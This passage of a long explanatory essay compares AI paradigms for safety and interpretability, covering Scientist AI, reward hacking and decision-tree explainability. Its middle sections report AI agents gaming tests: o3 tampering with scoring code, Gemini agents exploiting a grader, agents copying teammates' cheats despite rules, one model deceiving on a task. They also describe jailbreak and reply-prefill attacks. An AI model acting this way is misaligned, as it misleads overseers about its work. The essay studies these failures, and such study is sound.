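Under one proposed test for RL in a simulator, a policy is δ-aligned with confidence 1 − ν if a person reviews at least ln(1/ν)/δ random sequences and finds nothing wrong with any of them. About 300 sequences are enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% are acceptable. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million. The reviewer must also be able to recognise a bad sequence. In one example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy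 does so by making them less intelligent. If the simulator doesn't record intelligence, the reviewer will miss the decline.

They call RL in the real world categorically unsafe, because even collecting sequences to review could do harm. They imagine a fleet of cars rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and staying close to the speed limit. The cars all stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the speed limit. With existing technology, they foresaw danger from a product that is first trained on data, then released and improved by RL on its users. Today's language models are also trained on data first and then with RL, although much of the RL happens before release.

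### Scientist AI

Bengio disagrees with both Brandes and the theorem about the first of these stages. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on human text is dangerous too. People wrote the text in pursuit of their own goals, including self-preservation, and a model that continues it well will reproduce behaviour that serves those goals. A prompt can make the model imitate any of the characters in the data, including hostile ones. Bengio would therefore train the model to predict what is true instead of what a person would write. He told 80,000 Hours that this requires changing only the training objective and the way the data is processed.

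The Scientist AI design starts from an account of what makes an agent dangerous. An agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action is to report a probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that an ordinary classifier trained to fit its data has no goal, but that one trained to give one class twice as much weight has a preference. By that standard, a bank that penalises missed defaults twice as heavily as wrongly refused loans has given its decision tree a preference. Goal-directedness in this sense comes in degrees, and a small amount is evidently harmless.

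Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

If two theories fit the data equally well but one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the weight of the other. A neural network called the inference machine then estimates the answer to a question by averaging over the theories. Suppose another AI agent proposes an action, and there are two theories with equal weight. Under one, the action is harmless, and under the other, it has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. The average is 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. An ordinary network might rely entirely on the theory under which the action is harmless, since both theories fit the data equally well.

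*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a formal safety case. The proposed data processing would turn an online claim that a bridge is safe into the fact that a certain person made the claim on a certain date. Whether the bridge is safe becomes a separate, unobserved variable that the model has to estimate. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the consequences of releasing a prediction may not influence the choice of model. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model based on how well they performed after release.

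The main result concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind a guardrail:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are small.

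For R, the argument is that serious harm would take many underestimates of risk that fit together, and random errors seldom do. For C, the argument is that training contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes. The weak point is that a network which predicts planners very well might do some planning itself, and this single mechanism could produce all the coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such errors would still raise the training loss, but they accept that a hidden planner remains a concern.

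Their case also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor. The last exclusion is a large one because, as the 2025 proposal acknowledges, a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal and have other software carry out the answers. The whole system would then act as if it had goals, even though the predictor would still have none.

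Bengio launched LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" AI without hidden goals was possible. NVIDIA donated computing resources in July (LawZero, 2026), and Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million in September, according to Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026). The technical evidence has grown more slowly than the funding. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which accompanied the safety case, proposes experiments to test its assumptions but gives no results.

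Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven safety techniques against seven general ways of failing. They judged Scientist AI clearly free of four, including deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and RL from human feedback free of two. Their main doubt about Scientist AI was its capability, which they expect to be substantially below that of ordinary language models for the foreseeable future. They also thought that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, whatever its training. Private companies would be unlikely to accept the loss of capability, so Dung and Mai suggested public funding, which LawZero has now been promised.

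### Exploiting a flawed measure

Most of the evidence that rewards are dangerous comes from systems that scored well without doing what their designers wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the general pattern. People want A, which is hard to define, so they optimise B, which usually correlates with A. At first both improve, but with enough optimisation B keeps rising while A falls. In one story, probably apocryphal, a factory with a quota for the number of nails it produces makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If RL causes this problem, other techniques should largely escape it.

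Evolutionary algorithms have exploited flawed measures for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from the researchers involved, including two in which the programs contained no neural network and had learned nothing from human text. In one, an algorithm was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether the items in the output were in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In the other, Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stopped copying themselves whenever they met them.

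Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, was a symbolic program that invented its own rules of thumb and gave each a numerical worth. One rule reached nearly the highest possible worth by looking for other valuable rules and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers. Every rule in Eurisko was written in a form that Lenat could read, which let him see exactly what had happened but didn't prevent the exploit.

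Game-playing RL agents have done similar things. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, yet it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

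An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, and from outside this can look like the result of a faulty reward. In a well-known experiment that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues recount, an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The training levels hadn't distinguished collecting the coin from reaching the end, so more varied levels might have helped. A better measure wouldn't have, because the reward was already exactly right.

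Language models now do this in real software. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with scoring code or looked up the stored answers when asked to make programs faster. According to a 2026 column in Newsday, Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that every new model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. In a separate test, which the institute shut down, one of Anthropic's models had resorted to deception on a difficult task. The column calls RL the "original sin" of AI. Bengio blames both imitation and RL for agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks. He adds that larger models trained for longer are better at searching for ways to reach their goals.

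The older cases show that RL in the narrow sense isn't necessary for any of this. Evolution and Eurisko could fairly be grouped with RL because they also selected whatever scored best, but selection can produce the same result from a pure predictor. Suppose a developer asks a language model that has had no RL for many versions of a program and keeps the first that passes the tests. If one version in 10,000 solves the problem and one in 1,000 passes the tests without solving it, the developer's search will end with a fake solution ten times out of 11, even though the model was only predicting text.

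RL does add two risks. Choosing a fake program once doesn't change the language model, but rewarding it makes the model more likely to produce similar ones, and this behavior can spread to other tasks. An agent can also act on whatever produces its score, as o3 did with the scoring code.

Prediction has flaws of its own. A loan tree that grows until every past customer has their own leaf makes no errors on the training data but does badly on new applicants. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this overfitting to the nail factory, with the training score as B and performance on new cases as A. But the tree cannot improve its score by changing who repaid. The usual penalty for predictions also favors accurate probabilities. If 20% of a group default, a model that predicts a probability q has an average penalty of −0.2 log q − 0.8 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.2. This is close to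 what the bank wants for loan records, but further from what people want for human text, because a model that predicts text well also reproduces common mistakes.

Exploitation therefore seems to depend mainly on how hard a system searches and how far its score differs from what people want, and RL on very capable models makes both matter more. But the training objective doesn't fully determine how often a model cheats. METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of tasks and in fewer than 1% on another. It attributed the gap at least partly to o3 being able to read the whole scoring program in the first set.

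## The case that safety traits belong to particular systems

Muehlhauser had doubts about the common view he described in his 2013 MIRI essay, which ends with three questions about it. Would a method that is transparent in a small system still be transparent in a huge one? Do categories such as "logic-based" and "Bayesian network" predict transparency at all? How much of a system's transparency comes from the software people use to inspect it? Opponents of ranking paradigms can build much of their case from these questions, though most of the experimental evidence is recent.

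### Size and inspection tools

In his question about size, Muehlhauser compares systems of 200 rules or nodes with systems of 100,000. Because rules can interact, a reader might have to compare them in pairs, and the number of pairs grows from 19,900 to about five billion over that range. A user can at least query a Bayesian network for the probability of an event, while a large rule base may not support such a query.

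Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees all stop being transparent once they are big enough, however much time a person is allowed to study them. He also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed to make one prediction. A full tree with 20 levels of tests has about a million leaves, but each applicant passes through only 20 tests. An auditor could therefore explain any single refusal in a minute without understanding what the tree does overall.

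A compact network can be clearer than a tree even on a simple task. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose savings are at least as large as the loan they want, with both amounts in whole dollars from 1 to 10,000. A network needs one unit, which computes savings minus loan and approves if the result is zero or more. An ordinary decision tree, which compares one amount with one threshold at a time, needs at least 19,999 leaves. An applicant with $500 who wants $500 and an applicant with $800 who wants $800 cannot share an approving leaf, because that leaf would also approve someone with $500 who wants $800. Each of the 10,000 amounts therefore needs its own approving leaf. By the same reasoning, applicants who are one dollar short need 9,999 refusing leaves.

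The bank could shrink this tree to two leaves by adding a column for savings minus loan. Lipton points out that simple models often need such hand-made inputs to match deep networks, which usually work on nearly raw data. In his own work on hospital records, linear models came close to neural networks only with inputs so heavily processed that they had lost their intuitive meaning. Even a single weight can mislead, since a linear model may link flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also includes age and immune deficiency. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his categories and describes "inherently interpretable" models as highly varied.

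Muehlhauser mentions in a footnote that American forces shot down Iran Air Flight 655 partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear display. If a bank's screen showed staff only the word "refused" from the three-leaf loan tree, they would learn less from it than from a neural network whose screen let them change each input and see how the decision changed. If inspection tools matter this much, a ranking of paradigms partly reflects which tools happen to exist for them.

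### Translating one type of model into another

Muehlhauser doubts the categories because logical rules and Bayesian networks can express the same model, and the same doubt applies to trees and neural networks. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that every decision tree has an equivalent three-layer network. The four-unit copy of the loan tree was a simple network of a similar kind. *Editable XAI* (2026) uses this kind of translation. A person writes a decision tree, and software builds the matching network, with one neuron for the "true" outcome of each test and another for the "false" one.

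A relu network can also be translated into a decision tree. Once we know which relu units output zero, the rest of the calculation is a single linear formula, so a tree can test the units one by one and store the right formula in each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward relu network. The tests in these trees compare weighted sums of inputs with a threshold, so they are harder to read than "is the balance at least $60,000?"

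*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of its algorithm turning a network into a tree. The network has one hidden unit. It computes three scores, 0.001, 0 and relu(x), and picks the action with the highest score, or the earliest of these in a tie. The tree checks whether x is above 0 and, if so, whether x is above 0.001. It picks the third action if both are true and the first action otherwise.

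They then tried to prove that a network of this size would always drive a simulated car up a hill within a set number of steps. In 60,000 seconds (about 17 hours), their solver could handle up to 38 steps with the network and up to 64 with the equivalent tree. When they split the problem into short stages, verification with trees was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for a pole-balancing task. The tree and the network always choose the same action, so the difference in speed comes entirely from how the controller is represented. A proof about the tree also holds for the network, and Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the tree while still using the network as the controller.

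The main drawback is size. The 32 hidden units of the larger loan network have 2³² on-off combinations, about 4.3 billion, of which at most 18,769 can occur with only two inputs. Each of the 16 units in the first layer draws a line across the plane of balances and scores, and 16 lines make at most 137 regions. The second layer then cuts each region into at most 137 parts. With 16 inputs, the first layer alone can create 65,536 regions. Tree ensembles can also be hard to rewrite. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) proves that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, and *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) warns that the tree may grow too large to interpret.

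Transformers can be far worse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that accepts or rejects strings of symbols, and shows how to rewrite any such model as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order. For example, three rules pick out the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on: the last letter is b, every b comes right after an a, and every a except one at the start comes right after a b. The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer. An equivalent finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed list of states as it reads, can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. The proof uses fairly small transformers that can count up to 2^(2^N). An automaton needs a separate state for each number, which means about 18 quintillion states for N = 6.

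An exact translation of a model preserves every property that depends only on the model's outputs. If the loan network does badly in a recession, the equivalent tree will too, and a translated copy of an agent that blocks its own shutdown will also block it. The translation may not preserve how easy the model is to read, prove things about or change. To raise the minimum credit score to 620, the bank changes one number in the loan tree and two in the four-unit network, but it would probably have to retrain an ordinary network. Opponents of ranking conclude that robustness and cooperation with shutdown depend on the function a model computes, while transparency depends on the particular way that function is written down.

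This argument starts from a finished function, but the paradigm also affects which function a developer ends up with. A tree and a network trained on the same loan records will usually disagree about some unfamiliar applicants. An equivalent automaton is also no use to an auditor if it is too large for any computer to store. Developers can use an approximation instead. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) trains a tree to mimic a network's outputs. The tree's decisions are easier to explain, but it reaches them differently from the network, and because the match is only approximate, a proof about the tree does not cover the network.

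### Differences among 32 language models

Models of the same type can also differ widely in behaviour. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 openly available language models from 13 families, all transformers or close variants. The models were released between September 2023 and December 2025 and have 3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

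The researchers, who work at Huawei, used about 22,000 prompts from five safety data sets. Some prompts contained one of 56 known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The team also tried adding four variants of text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Another language model judged every response nine times, and the team used the majority verdict. A response counted as unsafe if either the answer or any visible reasoning was harmful, and the attack success rate is the percentage of prompts that led to an unsafe response. To score a model, the team took its highest attack success rate on each data set across these variants and averaged the five results.

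On this score, the safest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, outperformed others by up to 55 percentage points. Size did not explain the gaps, since larger models were more vulnerable in most families but safer in Google's Gemma family. The three safest models all use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each token. Li and colleagues could not tell whether this design helped, because the models also differed in training data and in how much safety work their developers had done.

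Further training could change a model's safety without changing its architecture. DeepSeek trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on examples of reasoning from its own R1 model, and the success rate of one type of attack on one data set rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Safety also varied in some cases with no change to the weights. Under the strongest attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses on one data set when it reasoned at length, but 35.2% of its responses were unsafe in its fast mode. For Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.6% to 96.5% when the attacker could write the opening of the model's reply. Whether an attacker can do this depends on the service used to access the model.

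The study measures the spread within one paradigm and gives no average for any other, so it cannot show how much of the total variation comes from differences between paradigms. It could not have included the loan tree, because the tree cannot answer a harmful request.

### The same model in different company

A model's behaviour can also depend on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, most of them with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and asked them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it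 could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

In some conditions, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout.

| What the gpt-5.6-luna agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Also a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
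| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Vaid thinks agents treated acceptance as permission, and the experiments that changed only the label support this. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every honest solution failed, which may be why many copied even a rejected cheat. Warnings helped if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

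Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 Gemini agents working on 71 open mathematics problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the group had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14% of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

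The choice of model still mattered in Vaid's experiments. After seeing one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Resistance to copying cheats may therefore be a trait of Claude Opus 5.5 on this task, but Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found in another setting that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would also have given a misleading picture of how it behaves in a team.

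All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself, so his results don't measure how often agents start cheating in ordinary use. Still, the agents that cheated 94% of the time and those that never cheated were all transformers.

### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). Their main example is a phishing email, which may say only that a project deadline is close and that the reader should open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A marketing department might ask for almost the same email, so a model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

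Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse where the harm happens, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also expect that a company can more easily spot a criminal from the hundreds of requests on one account than train a model to judge each request correctly. They think testers should use models to find out what new things attackers can do, since someone can always misuse a model.

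*AI safety is not a model property* makes an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, which it says a model should refuse to produce. It also says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to cheating on tasks than to misuse. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

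Today's agents weaken the phishing example somewhat. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has enough context to recognise the crime. A criminal can get round this by giving each step to a different agent, but that takes more work and some skill.

The argument also applies to models that seem harmless. One bank might use the loan tree to advise an officer who can overrule it, while another uses the same tree to refuse applicants automatically, with no appeals. The tree's mistakes do more harm to the second bank's customers.

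### Averages and worst cases

Someone who ranks paradigms can accept all of this evidence. Lipton's unwieldy trees show only that not every tree is transparent. Paradigms may still differ on average, even when individual models vary a lot. In the earlier example of legibility ratings, the paradigm accounted for only about 31% of the variance. But if those ratings roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen tree will be more legible than a randomly chosen network about 83% of the time. Knowing this would help a regulator who has to write a rule before seeing any models.

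Paradigms can also differ in how hard their systems are to analyze in the worst case. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer of the kind they study accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the time any general method needs can therefore grow doubly exponentially with the transformer's size. Answering the same question for a finite automaton takes time roughly proportional to the automaton's size, because a computer only has to follow the arrows from the starting state and check whether they lead to an accepting one.

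An opponent can reply that this comparison penalises transformers for being compact. The automaton is easy to check relative to its size, but it may be doubly exponentially larger than the equivalent transformer, so translating the transformer into an automaton first saves no work. This is a fair point about the theory, but a company that has trained a transformer has to check the compact version. The theorem doesn't establish how hard that will be for any particular model, since the hard cases rely on enormous counters that ordinary training may never produce.

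## Are trees, Bayesian networks and logic programs easier to understand?

Barceló and colleagues also use complexity theory to compare types of model by how hard their decisions are to explain. They consider models that take yes/no features and give a yes/no answer, and they pose explainability queries, which are precise questions about why a model gave a particular output. One type of model counts as more interpretable than another on a given query if a computer can provably answer the query more easily for the first type, under the usual complexity assumptions.

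The loan tree fits this framework once the balance and the score become yes/no features. Let x1 be 1 if the balance is below $60,000, and let x2 be 1 if the score is below 600. The bank refuses the loan whenever "x1 or x2" holds, meaning at least one of them is 1. The tree tests x1 first, and a value of 1 leads to refusal. Otherwise it tests x2, where 1 leads to refusal and 0 to approval.

Barceló and colleagues study three main queries:

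- *Minimum change required* asks for the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision. An applicant with the input (1,1) needs two changes, and one with (0,1) needs only one.
- *Minimum sufficient reason* asks for the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. For (0,1), the answer is x2 = 1.
- *Counting completions* fixes some features and asks how many ways of filling in the others produce a "yes", which here means a refusal. If x1 is 0 and x2 is open, the answer is one out of two. If both are open, it is three out of four.

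### How hard the queries are

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one seems to require searching a vast number of possibilities, as in a very large sudoku. coNP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample to a general claim. #P contains problems of counting solutions. The hardest problems in NP, coNP and #P are called NP-complete, coNP-complete and #P-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves every case of any of them quickly.

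The table gives results for three types of model. A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin, so every tree is also a diagram. The diagrams here never test the same feature twice on one path. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as a points system does. The table also has a row for checking a proposed sufficient reason.

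| Query | Decision diagrams, including trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems believed to be harder than NP, in which even checking a proposed solution can be coNP-complete. Checking is this hard for multilayer networks because a proposed reason for a decision is correct only if no combination of values for the other features reverses that decision.

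A computer can find the minimum change for a tree by working up from the leaves. For the applicant with input (1,1), it starts at the test of x2, where the applicant's own branch ends in a refusal and the other ends in an approval. Approval from that test therefore takes one change. At the test of x1, the applicant's own branch also ends in a refusal, and the other branch leads to the test of x2. Taking that branch means changing x1 as well, so the minimum is two changes. The computer visits each part of the tree once, so a tree with twice as many leaves takes about twice as long.

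Minimum sufficient reasons are harder to compute for trees than for perceptrons. In a perceptron, each feature pushes the total towards or away from the decision by a fixed amount, so a computer can keep the features that push hardest towards the decision and check that it holds even when the others take their least favourable values. In a tree, a feature's importance depends on which branch the applicant is on, so the computer may have to try many combinations of features.

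Perceptrons do worse on counting, mainly when their weights have many digits. If a points system has 40 yes/no items worth from 1 to 10 points each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible applicants but at most 401 possible totals. A computer can go through the items one at a time, keeping track of how many combinations give each total. With 20-digit weights, there may be far too many totals for this method. Even then, Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method can approximate the count for a perceptron, but under standard assumptions no fast method can do so for all multilayer networks.

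Some queries are therefore easier to answer for trees and for perceptrons than for multilayer networks, and none are harder, but neither trees nor perceptrons are easier than the other overall. Barceló and colleagues also prove that, under a further assumption and a limit on the number of digits in the weights, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

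The order can also change when the question is about the whole model. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that fixes every decision a model makes. For trees this task is in P, although it is NP-complete for a single decision. For linear models such as perceptrons, it is easy for a single decision but coNP-complete for the whole model. A points system with a threshold of 1,000 shows why. An item worth one point matters only if some of the other items can add up to exactly 999, and finding out whether they can may take a very long search.

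### Redundant tests in a tree

Many people treat the path through a tree as the explanation of its decision. But a path can include conditions that did not affect the outcome. For an applicant with a large balance and a low score, the path in the loan tree is "balance at least $60,000, score below 600, refuse". The low score is enough for refusal by itself, yet the path also lists the healthy balance as if it were a reason. If the tree tested the score first, the path for an applicant with a good score and a small balance would list the good score in the same way.

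Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that this redundancy can get much worse. Suppose a bank has m possible grounds for refusal, any one of which is sufficient. If every ground tested so far is absent, the decision depends on the rest, so the tree has to keep testing. Any tree that always gives the right answer, even the smallest possible one, therefore has a path on which the first m − 1 grounds tested are absent and the last is present. That last ground is enough to justify refusal, so with 20 grounds, 19 of the 20 statements in the explanation are unnecessary.

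In practice, paths in decision trees also often contain redundant features. Izza and colleagues trained trees on public data sets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, which is sold as a way to produce models that people can understand. On average, 46.9% of the paths in ITI's trees contained at least one redundant feature, compared with 32.1% for Interpretable AI, whose trees the researchers limited to six levels. On a thyroid data set, ITI produced a path with 40 tests for a decision that five features could explain. All 24 example trees that the researchers list from textbooks and research papers also had paths with redundant features.

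Trees built to be as small as possible also contained unnecessary tests. A program from Rudin's research group produced a tree for judging final positions in tic-tac-toe. One of its paths tests five squares, although two of them are enough to determine the answer. In a tree for predicting reoffending, one path tests prior offences, age and juvenile crimes, but the juvenile crimes don't affect the prediction.

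A computer can remove the redundancy by dropping one feature at a time and checking whether a path to a different decision becomes possible. In the loan example, the balance can be dropped because approval still requires a score of at least 600. Dropping the score opens a path to approval, so the score has to stay. Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

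The result is a reason from which no more features can be removed. It may not be the smallest reason, and finding the smallest is NP-complete. There may also be several such reasons. One path with ten tests had 39, each with two to four features, and a bank would have to choose which to give the applicant.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. This is a good argument against reading explanations straight off a tree, but a weaker one against ranking trees above networks, because a computer can shorten a tree's explanation in a fraction of a second, whereas for a multilayer network even checking a proposed explanation is coNP-complete.

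### From one tree to many

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, are usually more accurate than single trees, but they lose the single tree's advantage on these queries. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) proves that a tree ensemble falls into the same class as a multilayer network on all four queries in the table. A regulator who approves "tree-based models" because trees are easy to explain would therefore also approve ensembles, which by this measure are as hard to explain as neural networks.

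Reducing the number of trees helps, but making each tree smaller doesn't solve the problem, since the queries stay hard even if every tree has a small fixed size. With few trees, a computer can answer most of the queries by going through every combination of one leaf from each tree, discarding those whose leaves contradict each other, and working out the vote for the rest. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred such trees give 10²⁰⁰. Finding the minimum sufficient reason remains NP-hard even with few trees, as it already is for one.

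Linear models behave differently. A single one is easy to explain on most queries, but two together can be as hard to explain as a large ensemble. Suppose a bank lends only if two points systems both approve, and one requires at least 1,000 points while the other allows at most 1,000. The bank then lends only to applicants with exactly 1,000 points. Finding out whether a refused applicant could ever get a loan means working out whether some combination of items adds up to exactly 1,000. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues base their proof on it. Combining neural networks makes no such difference, because a computer can easily merge several into one larger network.

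Bassan and colleagues advise developers who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes explanations easier to compute, but people may prefer many shallow trees, since they can read a shallow tree in a minute and will probably give up on a deep one. Specialised solvers can explain many tree ensembles in practice, even though the problem is computationally hard in the worst case.

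### What these results leave out

Barceló and colleagues point out that most definitions of interpretability involve human judgement, and they do not present their own measure as definitive. It measures how much work a computer must do to answer a query. By this measure, a tree with a million leaves is easy to explain even though nobody could read it, because a computer can find the minimum change for any applicant in about a second.

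The measure is also relative to each model's own size, which favours trees that need thousands of leaves to compute what one network unit computes, as in the savings-and-loan example. The queries don't depend on what the features mean, so "x2 = 1" is a complete answer even if nobody knows what x2 stands for.

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring a model's size by its "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters it needs to classify a new case. This counts the tests and leaves in a tree, or the connections between units in a neural network. The loan tree scores 5, and the loan network with two layers of 16 units scores 304. Unlike the number of leaves or layers, decision complexity can be used to compare different types of model. But it counts the whole tree, although each applicant follows only one path. It also gives a tree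 with meaningless labels the same score as one with clear labels, so researchers still have to test whether people understand a model.

### Simple models and house prices

The largest of these tests found that seeing inside a model can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. For some, the model used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and for others it used eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

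In the opening experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict, which shows they understood it better. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups departed from the prediction by similar amounts, perhaps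 because that apartment was less unusual.

The researchers suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment. In a third experiment, with about 1,000 people, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments had. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

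The participants were members of the public working with linear models, so the results don't show how a trained auditor would do with a decision tree, but they do show that "understanding" covers different abilities. The ability that improved corresponds to Lipton's test of whether a person can work through a prediction, but people got worse at catching the model's errors, which some loan officers have to do. The amount of detail also mattered. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including people who saw no weights.

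### Learning from logic programs

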